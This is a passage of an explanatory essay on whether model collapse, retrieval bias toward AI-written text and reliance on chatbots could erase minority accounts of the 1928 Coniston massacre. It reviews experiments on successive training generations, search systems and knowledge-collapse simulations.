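Applying this to the real September patrol would begin with an open model whose training corpus is public. A researcher would count the independent passages on Coniston and the share that describe killings on the patrol, then ask the model ordinary questions about Coniston many times and count the answers that mention them. The exponent follows from the two shares:

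exponent = ln(odds in the answers) / ln(odds in the corpus)

A fall from 10% to 4.2% gives 1.43, which is 1/0.7. One event is not enough, because the preference may differ between an account with a 2% share and one with 30%. A low figure could also mean that the model never learned the account, and asking it directly about the patrol would help to check this.

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes using measurements from one generation to estimate the probability of losing a rare item within a set number of later ones. Researchers might then not need to train a long series of models. In the paper's protocol, each new model receives fixed amounts of fresh real data and of output from the model just before it. In practice, developers change their sources, filters and methods between models, so a forecast for several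 generations would need regular correction.

The model's answers also differ from the text that reaches the next corpus. Someone would have to find out which answers people publish, which of those pages pass the developers' filters, and how much of the old corpus the developers keep. They would also need to know what share of new writing about Coniston comes from humans. The estimate that models wrote or revised about 24% of web pages doesn't give that share, because an obscure massacre may attract far more or far less generated text than the average subject.

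Finally, the calculation assumes that human writing stays at 10%, an assumption Taori and Hashimoto list among the main limits of their work. If people who write about Coniston start taking their facts from chatbots, that share will fall, and the table's figures for corpora with new human text will be too high.

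## What experiments on successive training generations found

Researchers have trained chains of models, each on the previous one's output, and in some of these chains rare material fared worse than common material. But the models were small, and most of the experiments measured average performance, which can hold steady even when an account like that of the September patrol disappears.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

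Shumailov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on text. They *fine-tuned* OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller body of text.

The researchers cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block and had it write the next 64. They chose each continuation using beam search with five candidates at a time. They then trained the next model on the resulting synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and ran each chain five times. The prompts always came from the original articles, so some human text guided every generation.

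They scored the models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens of the text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after it. A perplexity of 34 means that the model did about as well as if it had been choosing among 34 equally likely tokens each time. When the researchers kept none of the original data, later models did worse by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of it at each generation, later models did only slightly worse. They also trained for ten passes through the data at each generation in the second setting, instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

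One prompt was about the masons who built medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled passage on Perpendicular Revival architecture, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition was causing the decline, so they penalised repeated phrases. The penalty made the later models worse, with perplexity about double that of the original model.

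The researchers also used the first model to score the text that later models wrote. Over the generations, the first model rated a growing share of this text as highly probable, as one would expect if rare material were becoming scarcer. But the later models also wrote some passages that the first model would practically never have produced. These were new errors, like the jackrabbits, rather than rare facts that had survived.

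Beam search probably exaggerates the narrowing, since Taori and Hashimoto found that it amplified a model's habits more than top-p sampling did.

### Eight meanings of one word

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. Most of them would not register the loss of a single historical account:

| What counts as collapse | Would the loss of the September patrol count? |
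|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in average error | No |
| Any rise in average error | Perhaps, but the rise would be tiny |
| Average error that grows without limit | No |
| Variety that shrinks towards zero | Only if nearly everything else went too |
| A change in how much extra data improves a model | No |
| Distinct clusters of data that vanish or merge | Yes, if the account forms its own cluster |
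| Rare material that disappears | Yes |
| Output unlike anything in the real data | No, but an invented arrest would |

Schaeffer and colleagues used the 2023 preprint of the OPT-125m experiment to show how easily researchers shift from one definition of collapse to another. The preprint defined collapse as the loss of tails and the merging of clusters, but in its language experiment, perplexity rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result shows neither effect. The experiment does fit the last definition in the table, because later models produced text that the original never would have, and the lasting rise in perplexity also fits the second.

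The version published in 2024 reports larger losses, but most of the objection still applies, because Shumailov and colleagues measured average perplexity and never checked whether a particular rare item had survived. The shift towards probable text deserves somewhat more weight than Schaeffer and colleagues give it, since a shrinking tail would produce that shift, but it doesn't show what disappeared.

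Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a generator of face images on its own output and found that a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gerstgrasser and co-authors concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing. Neither interpretation shows whether any rare kind of face had vanished.

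### Keeping the old data

The OPT-125m chain with no original data is a case of replacement, in which new data replaces the old. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this unrealistic because people don't delete the internet after training a model. They report that Gerstgrasser and co-authors (2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which new data is added to the old, and found that average error kept growing only under replacement. Kazdan and co-authors, and separately Dey and Donoho, proved similar results for simple mathematical models. Schaeffer co-wrote the papers led by Gerstgrasser and Kazdan, so this is partly a summary of Schaeffer's own work.

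Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, restate Kazdan's result for a bell curve. In each generation, one fits a bell curve to all the data collected so far, draws n new points from it and adds them to the pile. In the long run, the average fraction of the original variance that survives is

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

Accumulating data across generations preserves most of the overall variety. With 200 new points per generation, about 99% of the variance survives, and even with ten, about 84% does. If each generation's data replaces the earlier data instead, the variance shrinks to zero.

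It may still fail to protect a rare account, because average error hardly depends on rare text. If a share q of the text is rare, then

average error = (1 − q) × error on common text + q × error on rare text

Suppose that 0.1% of the text is rare and that the model's error is 3 on both rare and common text. If its error on rare text doubles to 6, the average rises only to 3.003. If its error on common text also falls from 3 to 2.99, the average falls to about 2.993, and anyone judging by the average would conclude that the model had improved.

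The bell curve has a similar limitation. If the data have one large hump and a small separate bump for a minority account, a single bell curve can match their mean and variance, but it has no bump. The minority account would be gone after the first fit, even though nearly all the variance would remain according to the formula.

Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading critics of the collapse story, distinguish average error from error on rare data. They knew of no work linking the loss of rare data to whether old data accumulate. They predict that average performance will not fall catastrophically but that models will lose some rare material, which is the part of the collapse story that matters most for minority accounts. They cannot say how much will be lost or how quickly.

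Developers also cannot keep training on an ever-growing dataset forever, so Kazdan and co-authors tried a compromise in which the dataset grows but each model learns from a fixed-size sample of it. Average error appeared to level off, though nobody had proved that it must. Rare accounts would fare worse. If nine generations each added as much text as the original corpus held, only a tenth of a sample the size of that corpus would be human-written. An account with ten original passages would have only one in the sample on average, unless the models had been repeating it.

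### Choosing which output to keep

Many developers filter synthetic text before training on it, which should help if the filter removes errors. Qiao and colleagues examined what happens when whoever selects the data has incomplete information, such as a hospital that can compare synthetic records only with those of its own patients.

They returned to the bell curve with accumulating data, but added only the new points closest to a preferred target. They proved that the variance then falls to zero, quickly at first and then more slowly, even though all the old data is kept. A quality filter that selected pages resembling the Board of Enquiry's report could narrow accounts of Coniston in the same way, because each round would add more text of that kind.

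Their experiments with image generators gave a less consistent picture. In each of ten rounds they generated four times as many images as they needed and kept a quarter. They compared random selection with three existing methods, using reference images that covered the categories unevenly. They also tried two methods of their own, in which ten parties pooled information about their images without sharing the images themselves. The table shows a score for diversity, where higher is better:

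| Selection | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | STL-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Three existing methods | 0.35–0.47 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Two pooled methods | 0.57–0.58 | 0.63–0.71 | 0.62–0.71 |

The existing methods reduced diversity below that of random selection only on CIFAR-10, and on faces they improved it considerably. The proof therefore describes a real danger, but only for selection that repeatedly favours one narrow target, which practical filters may not do. The pooled methods did best on all three datasets, which suggests that it matters a good deal how broad the reference material is.

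### Several models or one

Each of these chains had one model per generation, whereas the web contains the output of many. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* reports an experiment with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models, again on Wikipedia text. Each model in a group learned from its own share of the data. After every round, the researchers pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it among them again.

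A single model did best for the first two or three rounds. Over ten rounds, groups of four models had the lowest average perplexity. The group of sixteen did badly at first because each model was trained on so little text, but it improved later. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with original text hardly changed the best number of models.

When the researchers switched to a model with 350 million parameters, a single model deteriorated more sharply, and sixteen became the best number of models over ten rounds. This makes it less certain that larger models will preserve rare accounts. A larger model retains rarer facts from a given corpus, but it may also deteriorate more when trained on its own output. The experiment measured only average perplexity, so it can't show which effect would be stronger for an account of Coniston.

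The researchers also divided the data at random, so no model specialised in Aboriginal history or any other subject. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a community's own model would do. The researchers suggest that part of the benefit may have come simply from each model training on a smaller amount of bad text.

### Faces, and an attempt at repair

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tracked what happened to particular groups across successive image generators, trained under replacement on four datasets, including two of faces. At each generation, they produced 1,000 images and used classifiers to sort them by group.

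On CelebA, where gender defined the groups, the disadvantaged group fell to 0% of the images within ten generations. No other experiment here showed a group disappearing so clearly, but the images had deteriorated badly by then. They became useless for training a classifier somewhere between the first and fifth generations, so the later labels are for faces that were hard to classify.

The results differed on the other datasets. On FairFace, which has labels for race, age and gender, the images also deteriorated but the groups stayed in balance. In a set of coloured handwritten digits, both colour groups survived, but the digits all came to look something like an 8. Wyllie and colleagues concluded that it is hard to predict which category will take over. A minority group does not always vanish first, and a group can keep its share even after the images have lost nearly everything distinctive.

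They then tried to counteract the losses with reparative sampling, which gives disadvantaged groups a larger share of the training data. Suppose a training batch holds 100 images in four categories. The method draws 125 images from the previous generator, has classifiers label them, and tries to put 25 of each category into the batch. If the pool has only eight images of one category, all eight go in, and the other 17 places are filled with randomly chosen images, most of which will come from the majority.

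When the researchers applied this to the generators, it kept the groups and classes closer to their original balance on all four datasets, though it sometimes reduced accuracy. It worked poorly for the smallest groups in FairFace because the generator produced too few images of them to choose from. Wyllie and colleagues also warn that repeated selection can expose a rare group to more rounds of copying and labelling errors.

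Text would present the same difficulty. A developer could give extra weight to synthetic passages about the September patrol only while models were still writing them. Repeating one vague summary a hundred times would raise the patrol's share of the corpus but would not restore the seven encounters that Dick Kimber reconstructed. Someone would also have to know about the patrol to create a category for it. Fresh real data avoid this problem. When Wyllie and colleagues made half the training data real, the decline slowed considerably.

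The experiments also showed that checking each generation against the previous one can hide a decline in accuracy. In a separate set of tests, each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels. The classifiers scored nearly 100% against those labels in every generation, while their accuracy on the original data kept falling. An editor who checked a new AI-written article on Coniston against an older one could be falsely reassured in the same way.

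### Biographies of nurses and professors

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about 500 million parameters, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. Then they had it write new biographies, trained it further on those, and repeated the process five times, discarding the old synthetic data each time.

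The experiments used two kinds of prompts. In the *seeded* setting, the model completed a human-written biography from its first 30 tokens, so it wrote only about half of the resulting text. In the *few-shot* setting, it saw three human-written biographies as examples and wrote a new one from scratch.

After each round, the model was given real biographies and had to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, the researchers calculated the difference between its accuracy for men and for women, then averaged the squares of these differences to measure the gender gap. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from science to the humanities.

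| Setting | Gender gap at start | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds | MMLU at start | MMLU after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | 13.18 | 20.37 | 19.38 | 42.14% | 32.08% |
| Few-shot | 13.18 | 18.82 | 13.45 | 42.14% | 24.63% |

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before general ability declines. The first round supports this. The gap rose to about 16 in both settings, while the MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points in one and 1.6 in the other. Later evidence is more mixed. In the few-shot setting, the gap returned almost to its starting level and the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. But the model had also become worse at identifying professions, and a model that makes more mistakes about everyone may make them more evenly, so the smaller gap does not mean the model had become fair again.

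A gentler version of the experiment supports the argument better because the bias grew without a severe loss of ability. In every round, the researchers restarted from the same early model and trained it on the latest synthetic biographies. The gap ended at 17.92 in the seeded setting and 18.90 in the few-shot setting, while MMLU scores fell only to about 39% and 37%. However, the gap rose and fell by several points from round to round.

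The paper also reports that perplexity improved throughout, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text. If that text becomes more predictable, perplexity will improve even if the model gets no better at predicting human writing.

In the seeded chain, the changes mostly followed existing stereotypes. The model became relatively better at recognising women as nurses and men as professors. Encyclopedia biographies drafted with such a model might lean towards the more expected profession for women. These are changes in emphasis and association, and the experiment did not track whether the model retained facts about what any particular woman had done.

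### A category that kept its numbers

An experiment in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* shows how a simple count can miss a loss. The researchers trained small image generators on pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags making up 20%. Each new model learned from 128 images, 72 of them fresh real ones and 56 from the previous model. Before reusing the synthetic images, the researchers added random noise to the internal codes from which the generator produced them.

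After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers counted a bag as typical if the classifier was at least as confident about it as about the median real bag.

In each round, the noise made the classifier mistake some T-shirts for bags and made some typical bags look odd. The total number of bags stayed high, which hid the decline in typical ones. Without the noise, typical bags kept 82% of their share, so most of the damage came from the noise and a smaller part from training on synthetic images.

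This happened even though more than half of every training set was real data. The experiment was very small, and the researchers chose the noise themselves. Careless paraphrasing might distort text in a similar way, but nobody has shown that it does.

The result still suggests that tracking specific details is a better way to look for version loss than counting general mentions. The number of articles on Coniston that mention "Aboriginal accounts" might hold steady over several generations of models while the articles that name the waterholes or describe the September patrol disappear, as writers and models settle on a vague sentence about differing views.

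### Whether small communities are hit first

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that model collapse will reach low-resource communities first and harm them most. They count a community as low-resource if it has little text online or lacks the money to collect data or train models.

They argue that synthetic text could make up a larger share of new text in small languages, because how much human text a community publishes depends on its resources, while chatbots let almost anyone generate text cheaply. For example, a small language might gain 1,000 human-written pages and 3,000 generated ones in a year, while a large language gains a million human-written pages and half a million generated ones. The large language gains far more synthetic text, but synthetic text makes up three-quarters of the small language's new pages and only a third of the large one's.

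Jarvis and colleagues also question how far the reassuring calculations apply. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that, in a simple model of collapse, developers could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. That estimate is based on the enormous amount of text available overall. The expected time is proportional to the amount of data, so a community with very little text has much less time. Rare accounts would also disappear well before everything else did.

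Jarvis and colleagues themselves raise the main counterargument, that training can stabilise if it includes enough human data. They concede that collapse might then add no bias of its own, and that its apparent effects might instead result from unequal resources. They also concede that if every language had the same share of synthetic text, the large languages might suffer first, because some findings suggest that the damage grows with the amount of data.

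The experiments support this reply on average performance. Keeping 10% of the original text greatly reduced the damage to OPT-125m, and real images slowed the decline in the face experiments. But the reply depends on a supply of human text, which a low-resource community lacks. Greenlandic Wikipedia had almost no Greenlandic contributors, so telling its editors to add more human writing would not have solved the problem. The bags also show that a majority of real data doesn't always preserve a rare category's most characteristic features. The reply therefore works much better for English as a whole than for Greenlandic, or for a subject that only a few people have written about.

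The claim that small communities are hit first is a reasonable prediction, but Jarvis and colleagues have little direct evidence for it. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to measure the perplexity of sentences in several languages, and found it higher for Indonesian and Albanian than for English and French. When they added generated text, the languages moved closer together, but the biggest changes were in Swedish and Polish, which are not low-resource languages. They call the result preliminary, and they did not follow a minority language through a series of retrained models.

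More hopefully, research on how people pass language on has found that repeated learning can make a language more regular and easier to use. Jarvis and colleagues consider whether repeated training might likewise weed out falsehoods, since there are many ways to be wrong and no single error should dominate. This might remove an invented arrest that one model happened to produce, but it would not help with the Board's finding of self-defence, which dominates because an official inquiry issued it and newspapers repeated it.

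### How far the experiments are from history

None of these experiments followed a historical claim from one generation to the next. MMLU comes closest to testing factual knowledge, but it covers what textbooks teach. A small model's score can also fall because the model gets worse at answering multiple-choice questions.

Jarvis and colleagues cite one study closer to contested history. Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on a politically balanced set of American news, and the model came to favour right-leaning media. Simple sharpening cannot explain this, because it would leave two equally common versions equal. The drift more likely came from something the model had absorbed before the experiment. Balancing the accounts of Coniston in a corpus might therefore not be enough to keep later models balanced.

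A more direct test would be cheap by current standards. Researchers could invent several hundred historical events, each with a common version and a rare one, and add them to a training corpus in known proportions, much as Allen-Zhu and Li did with invented biographies. They could then train successive models under replacement and accumulation and ask each what happened. Asking separately about the rare version would distinguish version loss from access loss.

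The experiments were much smaller in scale than commercial models. The largest language model in the table below has about 500 million parameters, while DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than 3,000 times as many. The text experiments used at most about two million tokens of human text, and Olmo 3's main training mix has almost three million times as many.

| Study | Model | Data | Regime | Measured loss | Distance from history in large-scale pretraining |
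|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Language model, 125 million parameters | Wikipedia text, about 2 million tokens | Replacement, or 10% original data kept | Perplexity worse by 20 to 28 points, or only slightly worse | Right kind of text, but fine-tuning only and no test of facts |
| *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* | Groups of 1 to 16 language models, 124 to 355 million parameters each | Wikipedia text, 0.8 to 2.1 million tokens | Mostly replacement, ten rounds | Average perplexity rose most for a lone model | Random slices of data, no community accounts |
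| Proskurina and colleagues | Language model, about 500 million parameters | 27,752 biographies, about 2 million tokens | Replacement, five rounds | Gender gap from 13.18 to 19.38 or 13.45; MMLU down by 10 to 18 points | Real people, but a test of stereotypes and not of events |
| Wyllie and colleagues | Image generators | Faces and coloured digits | Replacement, or half real data | One group fell to 0% on CelebA; groups stayed balanced on FairFace | Images, with groups assigned by classifiers |
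| *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* | Small image generator | 128 pictures of clothing and bags per round | 56% fresh real data, six rounds | Typical bags down to 57% of their original share with noise, 82% without | Tiny image sets and artificial noise |
| Qiao and colleagues | Image generators | Objects, animals and faces | Fixed-size samples from a growing pile, ten rounds | Existing selection methods cut diversity below random on one dataset of three | Images, with selection standing in for a text filter |

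## How search and human writers pass the effect on

An AI-written article on Coniston can affect chatbots' answers before any developer trains a model on it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can search the web, so they may cite the article as soon as a search engine has indexed it. Search can also supply an account that a model never learned, but only if a page such as Dick Kimber's reconstruction of the September patrol is online and ranks highly, and the model uses it.

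Many people now see such answers without opening a chatbot, because Google's AI Overviews place generated summaries above the ordinary search results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found these summaries on 51.5% of a representative set of real queries.

### Whether search programs prefer machine-written text

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested *neural retrievers*, search programs that turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages that match best. The researchers had language models reword scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages without changing their meaning, then ran searches on a mix of the original and reworded versions. The retrievers tended to rank the reworded version above the human one.

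Later work traced much of this preference to the programs' training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result and tested retrievers from an earlier stage of training. On science questions, the retriever Contriever at first ranked the human version of the correct passage first 27.7% of the time and the AI version 22.7%. After further training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of queries and passages that people have marked as relevant, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers had mixed preferences before this training and favoured AI text after it.

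In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. They suggest that the passages people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than other passages. AI text has the same qualities, so a retriever that learns to treat them as signs of relevance will favour it. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) had attributed the pattern to the predictability of AI text, but Huang and colleagues found correlations of no more than 0.033 between predictability and a passage's score, so predictability can explain only a little of the pattern.

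If this explanation is right, a halting transcript of someone's memories of 1928 may rank below a polished summary even when a person wrote the summary.

The preference for AI-written text is not universal. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that keyword search favoured human text when people wrote the queries and AI text when a model had rephrased them. A chatbot that rewords a question before searching might therefore favour AI text. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model that judged the relevance of documents showed no strong preference for AI-written versions.

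Most of these tests compared two versions of the same content, so they show a bias based on wording. An AI paraphrase of Kimber that kept all seven encounters would spread the account even if it outranked the original. The account reaches fewer readers when the favoured pages leave out the patrol.

### When generated pages fill the index

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated a search index that gradually filled with AI answers. Five language models answered trivia questions using search results, and the researchers added the answers to the index before the next round. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. That figure is less surprising given the design, because adding five documents per question each round would be enough to fill all 50 places.

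The share of correct answers held steady, but the search results behind them became more uniform. By the tenth round, when a model answered wrongly, its top five results almost never contained the right answer, so a reader who doubted the answer and checked those results would rarely have found the correct one.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. They had a small model combine these pages into new articles written to rank well, and added up to 20 per question. They ranked the pages in two ways, by keywords and with a language model:

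| AI-written share of all pages | Share of top ten, keyword ranking | Share of top ten, model ranking | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69–70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69–71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68–70% |

AI-written pages were over-represented in the results, but answers did not get worse. The generated articles were more often correct than the pages they drew on. Yu and colleagues also tested articles with deliberately false names and figures, and the model ranking kept nearly all of them out of the top ten. That ranking would not filter out a summary of Coniston that merely omits the September patrol.

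*RAG Collapse* tested what happens to less common answers when a model retrieves its own writing. The researchers gave a model real web pages and collected ten answers to a question, such as which video games are the best of all time. They then turned answers into articles, put these among the sources and asked again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the ten answers ended up essentially the same. Items that few of the first answers mentioned usually disappeared, but chance also mattered. In one run, the game Half-Life went from appearing in all ten answers to appearing in none.

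The models cited articles based on their own answers 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human ones. Better quality explained only part of the difference. An article generated with a chatbot may therefore influence that chatbot most. However, the researchers added no new human pages as the rounds went on, and they left out factual questions with a single correct answer. They do not claim to have shown that real search systems are already narrowing in this way.

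Real search systems cite a good deal of AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classed about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines as AI-generated, with shares ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. *RAG Collapse* puts ChatGPT's share at 42.7% in June 2026, but many of its questions asked for the best product or business, a subject that attracts generated pages. Its figure for more general questions was 27.5%.

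Wikipedia's gaps also reach readers this way. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of five answer systems on 11,000 real queries. The systems cited Wikipedia more than any other site. If Wikipedia's article on Coniston omits the September patrol, an answer based on that article will probably omit it too, whatever the model learned in training.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

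People can look beyond a narrow answer by going to an archive or reading a book. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) uses a simulation to study when enough people would do so. In each round, 25 people choose between learning the traditional way, learning more easily through AI, and not learning at all.

Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Traditional learning draws a point from anywhere on the curve, while AI supplies only points within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle. The 100 most recent draws form public knowledge. People gain more when their draw moves public knowledge closer to the truth, so rare ideas should become more rewarding as others neglect them. People estimate each option's value from the results of earlier rounds.

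The simulation measures the gap between public knowledge, p, and the truth, q, by the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √(½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx)

The distance between the two curves is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. After nine generations, it was 0.09 when AI cost as much as traditional learning, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. Cheaper access to common knowledge therefore made the public's overall picture less accurate.

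The loss is progressive mainly because Peterson's model assumes that every ten rounds, a new generation takes existing public knowledge to be all there is and searches only within its limits. When Peterson removed this assumption, the tails shrank once and then stayed as they were. For Coniston, the assumption would mean that historians conclude nothing happened on the September patrol because recent summaries leave it out. Some might, but Kimber's work would still be in libraries, and a new historian could start from there.

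The cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations is also severe, because it puts more than 40% of the curve beyond AI's reach. At two standard deviations the effect was minimal, but the excluded 5% or so is where a minority account like that of the September patrol would be. Because the distance measures the whole curve, it could stay small even if a single rare account vanished.

People in the simulation could also offset a larger discount by learning faster which source was more valuable. Real readers may get no sign of the difference. Someone who reads a fluent answer about the Board of Enquiry has no reason to suspect that a trip to the archive would have turned up seven more encounters. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* describes a related simulation by Collins and co-authors in which people avoided the loss by learning for themselves whenever copying from an AI had failed them, but this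 also requires people to notice the failure.

There is little direct evidence on how people make this choice for reference questions. The 51.5% figure for AI Overviews measures how often Google offers a quick answer, not how often people read only that. The real saving in time and effort is surely more than 50% for someone choosing between a search box and a day in an archive, but most people who ask about Coniston would never have gone to the archive. For them, the AI answer replaces an encyclopedia article or nothing. Peterson's model fits historians, journalists and Wikipedia editors better, because what they read affects what others can read later.

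Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what the community knows, and AI advice reduces that effort. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) takes the risk seriously but objects that the result depends on how sharply people cut back their effort, which Acemoglu and his coauthors did not measure. It also questions their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. Both models leave out the possibility that AI makes the archive easier to use.

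### Fewer readers and fewer editors

Wikipedia appears to have lost some readers to AI answers. Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026) reports a University of Washington paper that found AI Overviews had cut visits to Wikipedia from search engines by about 5%. Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Total traffic is a poor substitute because it includes visits by AI companies' software. Jimmy Wales complained that these companies were "hammering us with millions of requests", according to Digital Journal's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026).

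Commentators often assume that fewer readers will mean fewer editors. O'Shei (2026), in *Wikipedia relied on a web that sent readers back*, argues that the fall in visits cuts off the supply of curious readers who become volunteers, but gives no figures for volunteers. Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell* reports that Elisabet Carrera, who runs Wikimedia Norge, says AI search undermines Wikipedia's model, but it gives no editor numbers either.

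The argument is plausible, but a 5% drop in visits from search need not mean 5% fewer new editors. Summaries may mainly satisfy readers who were unlikely to start editing, such as someone who only wanted the date of the Coniston killings. Existing editors may also continue despite a smaller audience. To show a decline in contributions, researchers would need counts of active and new editors from before and after AI Overviews arrived, ideally for each language edition. Even those counts could miss the effect on rare subjects, since the article on the September patrol may depend on one or two people.

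Contribution could also suffer, even with no loss of readers, if volunteers have to spend their time on other people's AI text, for example checking false citations instead of reading Kimber. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), an interviewee said that AI helps to find duplicate or poor posts but also floods moderators with questionable ones. Another thought that AI replies often lacked context and might discourage discussion. These are individual experiences, but they agree with what Wiki Education's staff found when they cleaned up AI-written articles.

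### When people repeat what a model told them

A person can write every word of an article and still take its contents from a chatbot. *RAG Collapse* gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article unaided. An AI detector would correctly classify the text as human-written, and Wikipedia's guideline against AI-written articles would be hard to apply to it. Writers who all relied on Google's top results could also produce similar articles, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

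Evidence that AI assistance makes people's writing more alike is stronger for style than for historical content. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) cites a paper by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha whose title states that AI suggestions "homogenize writing toward western styles and diminish cultural nuances". A Warlpiri author who accepted such suggestions might keep every fact about the patrol but lose the family's way of telling the story. A researcher could test whether assisted writers also include the same facts by asking two groups to write about Coniston from the same sources, one with a chatbot, and counting how many in each group mention the patrol.

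The answer matters because the earlier arithmetic relied on human writers to keep up the account's share, which settled at 8.3% when 75% of each corpus was new human text. Now suppose that half of those writers take their facts from the latest model and so mention the patrol only as often as it does. The rest still describe it 10% of the time:

next share = 37.5% × 10% + 62.5% × sharpened share

With the same sharpening, the account's share settles at about 4.5%. If 90% of the writers relied on the model, it would settle below 1%. A detector would classify 75% of the text as human-written in all three cases. These shares are invented, but they show that developers who want new human writing also need to know where the writers got their facts.

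### How search can uncover obscure sources

AI search can also lead people to pages they would not otherwise have found. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared the sources of several AI search engines with Google's ordinary results. Most of the AI engines cited somewhat less popular sites, and more than 40% of the links in AI Overviews were not among Google's top 100 results for the same query. A local history society's page on Coniston and the Central Land Council's brochure could both gain readers this way.

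A search that looks beyond the best-known sites may find an Aboriginal organisation's testimony, but it may also find a page that a travel company recently generated with AI. *Synthetic Sources?* found that the AI-generated pages cited by search engines came mostly from many minor sites. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found that Google's ordinary results were more likely than its AI answers to come from popular, government or educational sites, so they would favour the University of Newcastle's massacre database.

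Good machine translation could help an editor who already knows a dispute exists. A Romanian editor working on the Battle of Posada, for example, could use it to read the sources that only the Hungarian article cites. It would help less with recordings in Warlpiri, and no search program can find a tape that a family has never put online.

Communities that do publish their testimony may not want AI companies to use it. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found that sites that blocked Google's AI crawler were significantly less likely to appear in AI Overviews, even though Google had access to their content. If an Aboriginal archive blocked the crawler to keep control of its recordings, readers who relied on AI Overviews would be less likely to learn that the recordings exist.

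## What could preserve or restore minority accounts

If an account of the September patrol is already in print, developers could protect it by keeping old text, excluding machine-written text or giving rare sources more weight. None of these measures would add testimony that nobody has written down. People still have to record it, sometimes with help from AI, and some communities do not want the resulting records in a training corpus.

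### Copies from before AI writing

A developer could add the same collection of text from before ChatGPT to every new training corpus. The original passages on the patrol would then stay in training, however much generated text was added. This would weaken the sixth link, the crowding out of human writing, but only if the old text kept a fixed share of the corpus. If new text were simply added to the old, the account's share would still fall. The collection would also leave out anything people wrote later.

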